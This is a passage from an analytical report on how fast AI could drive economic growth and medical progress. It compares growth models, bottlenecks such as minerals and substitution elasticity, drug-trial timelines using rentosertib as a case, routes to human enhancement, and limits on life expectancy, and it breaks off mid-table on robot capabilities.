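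Minerals look like a smaller problem. Mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely slow the rest of the economy. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper, and in an economy ten times the present size they would be digging ore that is about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace most copper wiring, and motors wound with it would need to be only about 1.3 times larger.

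The economy could produce a billion robots without growing to 200 times its present size. Robot-making accounts for only 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and robots at first multiply faster than everything else because there are almost none to begin with. The worst copper shortages might therefore come after robots have replaced most manual labour.

The case of chips is less settled. Another reader expected chip factories to become the main bottleneck because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. But Binder had not studied chipmaking in detail and conceded that the problem might not show up in the model, where chipmaking is part of a broader industry.

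### Demand and regulation

There would also have to be demand for all this output. Binder estimates that raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical production, so people's ordinary wants could absorb at least the first three doublings. Further growth might depend on governments competing for military power.

Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours, so "someone would say yes." This is a political prediction that input-output tables can't support. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible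 but reveal "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the model gives the highest growth rate that factories could sustain, and people may choose a lower one.

Regulation could spoil a ten-year forecast just by slowing the build-out. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that, with half of output reinvested, electricity output would double after 4.3 years if new equipment takes six months to come into use, and after 5.8 years if it takes a year. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, six extra months of permits and inspections on each project would move the first doubling from early 2034 to late 2035.

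## Economic models of growth and bottlenecks

Unlike Binder, economists usually forecast GDP, and their forecasts differ far more than their methods do. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) compares estimates of how much AI will add to growth: 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points from economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about 0.3 points from those at the European Central Bank, and 30 points from those at Epoch AI.

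Most such estimates rest on a production function, an equation for how much an economy makes from given amounts of labour, machines and other inputs. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one alone is useless. Above one, an economy can keep growing by adding more of one input while the other stays fixed. Most economists estimate that the elasticity between machines and workers is currently one or less, which is why adding machines alone has never sustained growth.

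### Machines that replace their operators

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with the extreme case of machines that can do everything a worker can. Output is then

Y = AK + BL

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is what one machine produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces in a year. As an invented example, suppose $100 of machinery makes $50 of goods a year. The owners spend $20 of this output on new machinery, and $5 of the old machinery wears out. The stock of machines grows by 15 per cent, and so does its output, because the new machines need no new operators. The same thing happens the next year. If research also raises A, growth speeds up from year to year. Workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

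Land and minerals slow this process less than one might expect, because they earn under 5 per cent of income. In a version of the model with a fixed resource, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the income share of inputs in fixed supply. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year while labour is in fixed supply and earns two-thirds of income, and by 20 per cent once only natural resources are. The 20 per cent figure assumes that the resource share stays at 5 per cent. If resources ran short, their share would rise and growth would slow.

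Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out how cheap AI workers would have to be. They call growth explosive when world output rises by 30 per cent a year. In their simplest model, which has no technological progress at all, growth passes that rate if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost of enough computing to do one worker's job, and s is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, based on chip prices and a guess at the human brain's computing power. At that cost, s would have to be 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a Western country.

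The $15,000 covers an AI worker's computing but not a robot body. Adding a $30,000 robot, the price Binder assumed, would triple the cost and raise the required investment to 43 per cent of output, although a robot working day and night would do more than one person's work. The guess about how much computing matches a human brain matters even more. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even, but by the end of the century, not within a decade.

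Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the transition from today's AI to full automation. Spending on chips and AI research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's long-run consumption. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year when AI could do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth of 30 per cent a year required AI to be able to do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

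Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: investors don't know how far automation will go, AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Modelled growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies.

The default settings give results that are hard to believe, though. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, a figure that Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI also concedes that the model lets AI without a body do every job, including those that would need a robot. However, *GATE* also leaves out technological progress outside AI and computing, which lowers its growth forecasts because AI cannot speed up the rest of research.

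### Why unlimited output of one thing may add little

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in his day, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on concerts, teaching and nursing, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate of its slowest parts.

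Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. In their model, output requires many tasks, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Machines gradually take over more tasks, and workers do the rest. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as people's share of the work shrinks towards zero.

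A small example shows how strong a bottleneck can be. Suppose an economy needs thinking, C, and physical work, P, in equal measure, with an elasticity of one half. Output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

When C and P are both 1, Y is 1. If P stays at 1, doubling the amount of thinking, C, raises Y to 1.33, while ten times as much raises it to 1.82 and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As C grows without limit, Y approaches 2, because 0.5/C approaches zero while 0.5/P stays at 0.5.

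This holds physical work fixed. If everyone who used to do cognitive work switched to physical work, doubling the total amount, output would reach 4.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general rule. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become unlimited and everything else stays fixed, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The table applies the rule to several shares.

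| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 33% (thinking jobs) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 89 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so unlimited thinking adds only 18 per cent to GDP. *GATE* uses about 0.6 between different kinds of labour, and lets machinery substitute for labour more easily than one kind of labour substitutes for another. The choice of elasticity hardly affects the results if AI automates only software, but it affects them enormously once AI can do nearly everything.

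Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time as machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its pace since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines of every kind improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, which means the model has stopped working. But if people must always do even a few per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

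Computing is the best historical evidence for this view. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year throughout. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Powerful AI would by definition make that decision too, so the history of computing is a better guide to AI as a tool than to AI that replaces its user.

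Some of the inputs to Jones and Tonetti's model are shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The elasticity could also be too low for a long forecast, because companies eventually redesign their work around whatever is scarce. Trammell and Korinek note that this happens with energy, whose estimated elasticity is often far below one over short periods but rises over longer ones.

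Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes Jones and Tonetti's timing. In the version it discusses, their fastest case reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, because automation will come sooner than even that case allows. This objection is serious if the AI companies' timetables are right, because the fastest case assumes that every machine improves at the computer industry's past rate, not that AI can do all mental work by 2028.

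### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate depends less on bottlenecks. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces the share of tasks to two earlier studies. One estimated that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, and the other implied that using it would be profitable in 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent. Multiplying this by an average saving of about 14 per cent gives Acemoglu's result, a rise in productivity of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. With some extra investment, GDP would be 0.93 to 1.16 per cent higher. The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2025) quotes an upper bound of 1.4 to 1.56 per cent.

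The obvious criticism is that the list of tasks dates from 2023, when AI could not finish a day's programming job or prove a famous conjecture. The calculation in effect holds AI's abilities near that level for ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also criticizes the paper for claiming to cover all of AI's economic effects while leaving out the most important ones. Acemoglu accepts part of this. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks the estimate could change considerably if AI affects more tasks or discovers new materials, drugs or services. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

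Even with better data, this method would not forecast explosive growth. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the formula would give a gain of 25 per cent over ten years, or a little over 2 per cent a year. The formula counts each saving once and leaves out the feedback loop in which extra output pays for more machine workers. It is also an approximation for small changes, so it is unreliable for an economy in which half the work moves from people to machines.

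### What separates the camps

Four factors explain most of the disagreement: how much work machines take over, how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones, how much people invest, and whether AI also speeds up research.

| Model | Work machines take over | Elasticity | Investment | Does AI speed up research? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | About 5% of tasks | Plays little part | Small response | No | GDP about 1% higher after ten years |
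| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | Gradually more, as since 1950 | 0.3 | 20% of GDP | Yes | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Faster, as in the computer industry | 0.3 | 20% of GDP | Yes | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040 |
| *GATE*, default | Eventually everything | About 0.6 | Whatever the planner thinks best | No | Growth above 20% at 30% of tasks |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, simplest model | Everything | AI replaces workers completely | 20% of output | No | Growth of 30% or more |

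Research matters less in these models than in the argument for a compressed century. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI does all the research but production still needs people. Because ideas get harder to find, automating research raises long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows at 1 per cent a year, that is an increase from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent.

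Before settling at that rate, the economy would grow faster for a time as more computing went into research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if the software were as efficient as a brain. This burst matters more to a ten-year forecast than the long-run rate does, so the long-run result doesn't refute the compressed century. If AI also replaces workers in production, research raises output and output funds more research, and growth keeps accelerating until resources run short.

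Companies' incentives might also limit research. An inventor profits only until someone invents something better, so few companies would fund an invention that a rival will make obsolete within weeks. In some of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, this lack of incentive prevents automated research from raising growth at all.

Full replacement of workers doesn't always lead to explosive growth. The research institute RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was higher in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6, which RAND describes as an upper bound on the benefit.

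### Models that separate thinking from physical work

*GATE* treats mental and manual tasks alike, so it cannot show what happens if AI arrives years before good robots. A few newer models can. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes even thought-intensive work such as surgery and classroom teaching. AI replaces people easily only in the intelligence sector. In the baseline, each sector needs the other, so extra AI soon adds very little to output.

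In Kording and Marinescu's model, displaced office workers move into physical jobs. Their wages rise at first because the economy is richer, then fall as more people take those jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising during automation and then level off. Kording and Marinescu chose several of the model's settings for illustration, so the order of events is more informative than the size of the effects.

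Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates how much later machines would take over physical work than mental work. Hans Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking things up, can be much harder for computers than mathematics. Bara assumes that automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of mental work. In the model, machines then take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. In the years between, workers still earn half of all income.

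Those dates depend on computing power growing by only about 22 per cent a year. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, mental work would take 2.5 years and physical work about 20. The ten-million-fold gap is also at the top of the range that Bara's sources imply. Still, 20 years is far too long for a forecast that everything will be transformed together within a decade. Bara's model also counts only the robots' computing, not the time needed to build them.

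*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead distinguishes machines, including robots and chips, from the instructions that people or AI give them. Better instructions are of limited use without more machines, so once AI can give all the instructions, growth depends on how quickly the economy can build machines, a question Binder tries to answer.

In all three models, one field can advance rapidly while the economy as a whole barely grows. In 2026, famous mathematical problems were solved more than 60 times as fast as before, but nobody would expect this to show up in GDP. A treatment that slowed ageing could transform people's health and still do little for growth within the decade. Under Jones and Tonetti's rule with an elasticity of one half, unlimited output from an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy would give a one-time increase in total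 output of about 2 per cent.

Robots are different because physical work is the bottleneck. In the two-task example, doubling physical work raises output by a third today, but would double output once thinking is unlimited. AI that succeeds at mental work would therefore make robots more valuable and give investors more reason to fund them. This coupling works through prices and would operate even if AI contributed nothing to the design of robots.

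Until those robots arrive, there is a limit to how much AI can add to growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited thinking would raise output by 18 per cent. Spread over ten years, that gain would lift growth from about 2 per cent a year to 3.7, just short of the modest threshold of 4 to 5 per cent. Their calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If all of them moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be nearly 50 per cent and growth would be about 6 per cent a year. That would pass the modest threshold without any new robots, but would be far below the radical threshold of at least 41 per cent.

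## Evidence from medicine and human enhancement

Drugs have become more expensive to develop even though researchers' tools have improved enormously. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) compiles figures showing that DNA sequencing has improved about a billion-fold and the chemistry for making test compounds about 800-fold. Yet a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, now yields about one-eightieth as many new drugs as in 1950. AI could do better by helping researchers choose which drugs to try, whereas cheap sequencing only gave them more data. But the figures show that a huge gain at one step of drug development can be lost at the next.

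The next step is testing in people. By OpenAI's figures, the median new drug spends 8.3 years in clinical development, out of 12 to 15 years from first research to approval. Only 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter human trials are approved. Regulatory review is a small part of the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now takes 9.9 months, down from 26.6 in 1992. Trials have become longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

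### One drug from idea to approval

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a well-documented case of AI speeding up the early steps of drug development. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. One AI system picked out the protein TNIK as a promising target, and another designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from target to drug candidate. The industry usually takes two and a half to four years, according to *AI Meets IPF*, the company's account of the project.

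After that, development went at an ordinary pace. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's planned dates, which are in the last four rows of the table.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 |
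| Company has a drug candidate | Mid-2021 |
| Trials in healthy people begin | By mid-2022 |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| Phase 3 trial, first patient | September 2026 |
| Phase 3 trial, last patient enrols | November 2028 |
| First results | December 2029 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 |
| Approval, if the drug works | September 2030 |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 dose on 9 September. If the drug is approved on schedule, approval will come ten years and nine months after the AI found the target. Had the AI produced the candidate in an afternoon instead of 18 months, the project would still take nine years and three months, making it only 1.16 times as fast.

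Much of the remaining delay comes from starting trials and enrolling patients, which has little to do with biology. Two years passed between the end of the Phase 2a trial and the first Phase 3 patient. Each Phase 3 patient takes the drug for only a year, but the company expects to need 26 months to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites. A better-designed molecule would not shorten either wait, but more money and more hospitals could shorten both, and AI might help to find patients.

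Trials limit the speed of any drug programme, just as slow experiments limit research. If trials and review take six years of a ten-year programme, making everything else instant would make the programme only 1.7 times as fast. Also halving the time for trials and review would make it 3.3 times as fast.

If AI chose drug candidates so well that all of them succeeded, the same number of first trials would lead to nearly 13 times as many approvals, though none would come sooner.

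### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

Companies test a drug in three phases, and the evidence so far suggests that AI helps most with the first. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, and the table compares their results with those of ordinary drugs. The ranges for ordinary drugs are wide because the sources cover different drugs and periods.

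| Phase | Main question | Typical length | Ordinary drugs that succeed | AI-discovered drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 50–70% | 80–90% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33–40% | About 40% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–58% | Too few to say |

The first-phase result rests on 21 successes among 24 molecules, so the true rate could be from about 68 to 97 per cent. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that safety and dosing depend heavily on the molecule, and AI can learn from data on thousands of other molecules. Whether the drug helps patients also depends on whether the researchers have understood the disease, and the data on disease are much poorer.

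Several drugs developed with AI have failed. IntuitionLabs lists a BenevolentAI drug that missed its goals in 2023, and Exscientia's DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, which the company abandoned after two years. Schrödinger halted another in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds a drug for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial. Most drugs developed without AI fail too, so these cases show only that AI does not prevent every failure.

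By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the agency should decide in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The number of candidates is growing, and IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) describes Phase 2 as a bottleneck that AI-discovered drugs get through no faster than others.

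Rentosertib's Phase 2a results were encouraging but weak. Doctors gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest single dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. Each average was uncertain by roughly 90 millilitres either way. By a rough calculation from those ranges, the difference between the groups was 119 millilitres, give or take about 125, so chance could just about explain it. Choosing the best of three groups also tends to make a drug look more effective than it is. The trial mainly tested safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that side effects such as liver toxicity were rare.

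The Phase 3 trial is a much stronger test. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes a design in which 320 patients take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Success would show that AI can find a new target and a drug that works on it.

### Designing proteins is faster than testing them

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. In laboratory tests, about 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, and there was evidence of binding to all five target molecules. Specialised models still helped supply and choose the sequences.

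A success rate of one in nine is enough when candidates are easy to test, as they were in mathematics. A laboratory that makes 100 such designs can expect about 11 to bind. But binding only means that the protein sticks to its target. A drug also has to reach the right tissue and improve the disease without doing too much harm, which no laboratory can test in a dish. The new models therefore speed up what had already become the fastest part of drug development.

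Laboratory work in general is harder to speed up. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, but that such laboratories can still automate only particular workflows. McCarty quotes a biologist whose team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot would have had to notice an oily film it had not been told to look for.

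Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the news site Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biological research because the work requires constant small decisions and a very dexterous hand. Better robots would allow more experiments, though human cells would still divide only about once a day.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei repeated his forecast of one-year trials to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His reason is that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials and can qualify for faster approval.

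Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is a good example because rat experiments predict unusually well which drugs will work in people. About 84 per cent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet these trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break bones. Companies have largely given up on new osteoporosis drugs, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

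Osteoporosis is strong evidence against the idea that reliable drugs get quick trials. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, whose point is about the size of the effect. Statisticians use an approximate formula for how many fractures, infections or deaths a trial has to record:

d = 42 / (ln h)²

Here h is the rate of such events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. The 42 is set to give the trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A trial of a drug that cuts fractures by a fifth (h = 0.8) needs about 840 fractures, while a trial of one that halves them needs 87. With the same number of patients, the trial of the better drug would finish in about an eighth of the time.

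The Covid-19 vaccines, which Amodei cites as a precedent, were developed quickly because they had a very large effect and because conditions were unusually favorable. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and recorded 170 infections in under four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Infections accumulated quickly because of the pandemic. Governments had also paid for factories before the results were in, and scientists already had years of research on related viruses. A trial of a cancer drug with just as large an effect could still take years to show whether patients live longer.

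A drug's large effect also doesn't make rare or late harms easier to detect. If none of 300 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 100. Denosumab, an effective osteoporosis drug, went on sale in 2010, but doctors took several years to recognise that patients who stop taking it can suffer several spinal fractures in quick succession. A one-year trial in which patients kept taking the drug would have missed this.

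Regulators accept less evidence when a patient has little to lose. In early 2025, as OpenAI recounts, a team developed a gene-editing treatment for one infant in six months. The baby had a rare and often fatal disease, so waiting was also dangerous. Healthy people who want to be healthier have much more to lose and can wait safely.

### How long it would take to show slower ageing

Teslo considers ageing the most extreme case, and thinks researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show an effect on death rates. That is probably too pessimistic for a very powerful treatment. The table applies the same statistical reasoning to volunteers aged 70. It assumes that about 2 per cent of them would die in the first year without treatment, that the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, and that everyone enrols on the same day.

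| What the treatment does | Trial of 3,000 people | Trial of 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Halves death rates at once | Just under 2 years | 2 to 3 months |
| Cuts death rates by a fifth at once | 11 years | 18 months |
| Halves the speed of ageing from then on | 10 years | 5 years |

The effects of a treatment that made old people biologically younger would show up quickly. A treatment that halved the speed of ageing would be among the greatest discoveries in medicine, but after two years a patient would be only one year biologically younger than an untreated person of the same age. Researchers would struggle to detect that difference in a small trial.

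A trial can get results sooner by counting diseases than by counting deaths, because diseases are more common. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would take this approach. It would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age, which is almost exactly the modest threshold for biology. Its organisers spent most of the decade after 2015 looking for money, because metformin is a cheap generic drug and nobody stands to profit from it. If a trial of this kind began in early 2027, it would report in 2033.

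### Which rules to change

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests. Simulations might predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and which dose to use. Trials could also use "synthetic control arms", which replace some placebo patients with existing patient data. He also wants faster approval for treatments that work very well "out of the blue".

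Teslo instead proposes making early human trials faster and more numerous, arguing that AI trained mostly on cells and animals will not learn enough about people. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the organisers have notified the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this gets drugs into patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

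The two agree about surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that reliably predict a later benefit, as when bone density stands in for fractures. Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. The FDA accepts them in about 92 per cent of its approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money.

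A surrogate for ageing, meaning a measure that trials could use in place of disease and death, would do more than any other reform to make a joint forecast likely to come true, because it could cut a ten-year trial to one or two years. Insilico and others have built "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. But to validate a clock, researchers must show that a treatment which turns it back also prevents disease and death, and the first such demonstration needs a long trial. AI could speed up the analysis, but the effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

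### Four routes to enhancement

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns treatment. Enhancement is further behind, and its four main routes differ mostly in how long it would take to see results in adults.

Couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay companies to score their embryos on thousands of genetic variants, then choose which to implant. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the best-scoring embryo would on average gain about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. The scores have improved since, and in 2024 the *Guardian* reported that one company was advertising a gain of more than six IQ points. That is still less than half of the typical spread between people, and only about one American baby in 40 is conceived through IVF. The first child chosen this way was born in 2020 and will turn 18 in 2038.

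Embryo editing could in principle go further, since parents would not be limited to the variants they already carry. The only confirmed births from edited embryos are three children in China, the first two of them twins born in 2018. The scientist He Jiankui had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications to do so, but at least one American company, Preventive, has raised money to study the technique. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so useful enhancement would require many accurate edits in the same embryo.

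The twins will become adults in 2036, but their edit was not meant to raise any ability. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 and worked out a perfect set of edits on its first day, the earliest edited children would be born in 2029 and reach 20 in 2049. Greater intelligence would not make children grow up faster, so neither embryo technology can change adults within the decade, however it is counted.

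Cellular reprogramming is meant for people who are already alive. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Brief exposure to them seems to make cells younger while preserving their function, but long exposure can cause tumours. Three of the genes restored some sight in mice with damaged optic nerves. In January 2026 the FDA cleared the company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, in people with glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve. An AI model from OpenAI has also redesigned two of the proteins these genes encode, and in laboratory dishes the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold.

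The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and doctors can look inside it, but success there would only provide a treatment for eye disease. Rejuvenating a whole body would require getting the genes safely into many kinds of cell. Researchers would also want long animal tests, but Kimmel told Transformer that measuring primate lifespans at scale is impractical.

Brain implants give the quickest results. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had its device, which lets paralysed people control a computer by thought within weeks of surgery. So far, implants restore lost abilities but do not exceed normal ones. Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. A healthy person would gain little from a device slower than their own voice, and would face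 the risks of brain surgery to get it.

| Route | Stage in 2026 | Legal position | Shortest time to an effect in adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | On sale, with small predicted gains | Legal in the United States; British clinics may not select by such scores | About 19 years |
| Embryo editing | Three known births; companies doing research | Prohibited in most countries that have a policy | About 20 years |
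| Cellular reprogramming | First human trial, for eye disease | Legal in approved trials; no established route for approving a drug against ageing itself | Months in the eye; roughly 2 to 10 years for ageing |
| Brain implants | Small trials in disabled people | Legal in approved trials for patients | Weeks |

A forecast of enhancement by 2036 depends mainly on a drug or gene therapy against ageing, or on implants much better than today's. The drug or gene therapy would probably need to enter a large trial by about 2030.

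### The ceiling on life expectancy

Demographers doubt the radical threshold of 20 extra years of life for a different reason. Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, examined the eight countries with the longest-lived people, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years, but the gains slowed, especially after 2010. They conclude that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing.

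Saving a baby from an infection can add 80 years to a life, but rich countries have already made nearly all of those gains. Saving an 85-year-old from cancer adds far less, because heart disease or dementia usually follows soon after. Olshansky earlier estimated that eliminating every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, so Amodei's forecast that most cancers will disappear could come true without bringing anyone close to age 150.

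Other demographers point out that predictions of a ceiling on life expectancy have often been wrong. Oeppen and Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about two and a half years per decade for 160 years, passing the proposed limits an average of five years after their publication. Olshansky suggested in 1990 that national life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85. Japanese women passed that age in the early 2000s, but by 2019 no large country had reached it for men and women combined, so this limit has held up better than most.

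Forecasters of powerful AI can reply more simply that the slowdown happened in a world without drugs against ageing. Olshansky and colleagues accept this and make an explicit exception for such drugs. Their data are strong evidence that curing diseases one at a time will not add 20 years, but don't show whether a treatment for ageing is possible. In 2000 Olshansky made a related bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks someone alive then will reach 150. Their heirs are due to settle the bet in 2150.

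## Evidence from working robots and economic data

A customer can tell within weeks whether a robot does its job, whereas a claim about ageing can take decades to settle. In late 2026, robots move around well but still handle objects poorly outside warehouses and a few factories. Governments also publish economic figures every month, but so many things affect them that AI's effect is hard to isolate.

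### What robots do reliably

Epoch AI rated 14 tasks on the five-stage scale from early research to production. For each task, it assessed the best robot of any shape on its success rate, speed compared with a person, cost and ability to handle new places and objects, which roboticists call transfer. It excluded robots that follow a script or are remotely operated.

| Stage | Handling objects | Getting around |
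|---|---|---|
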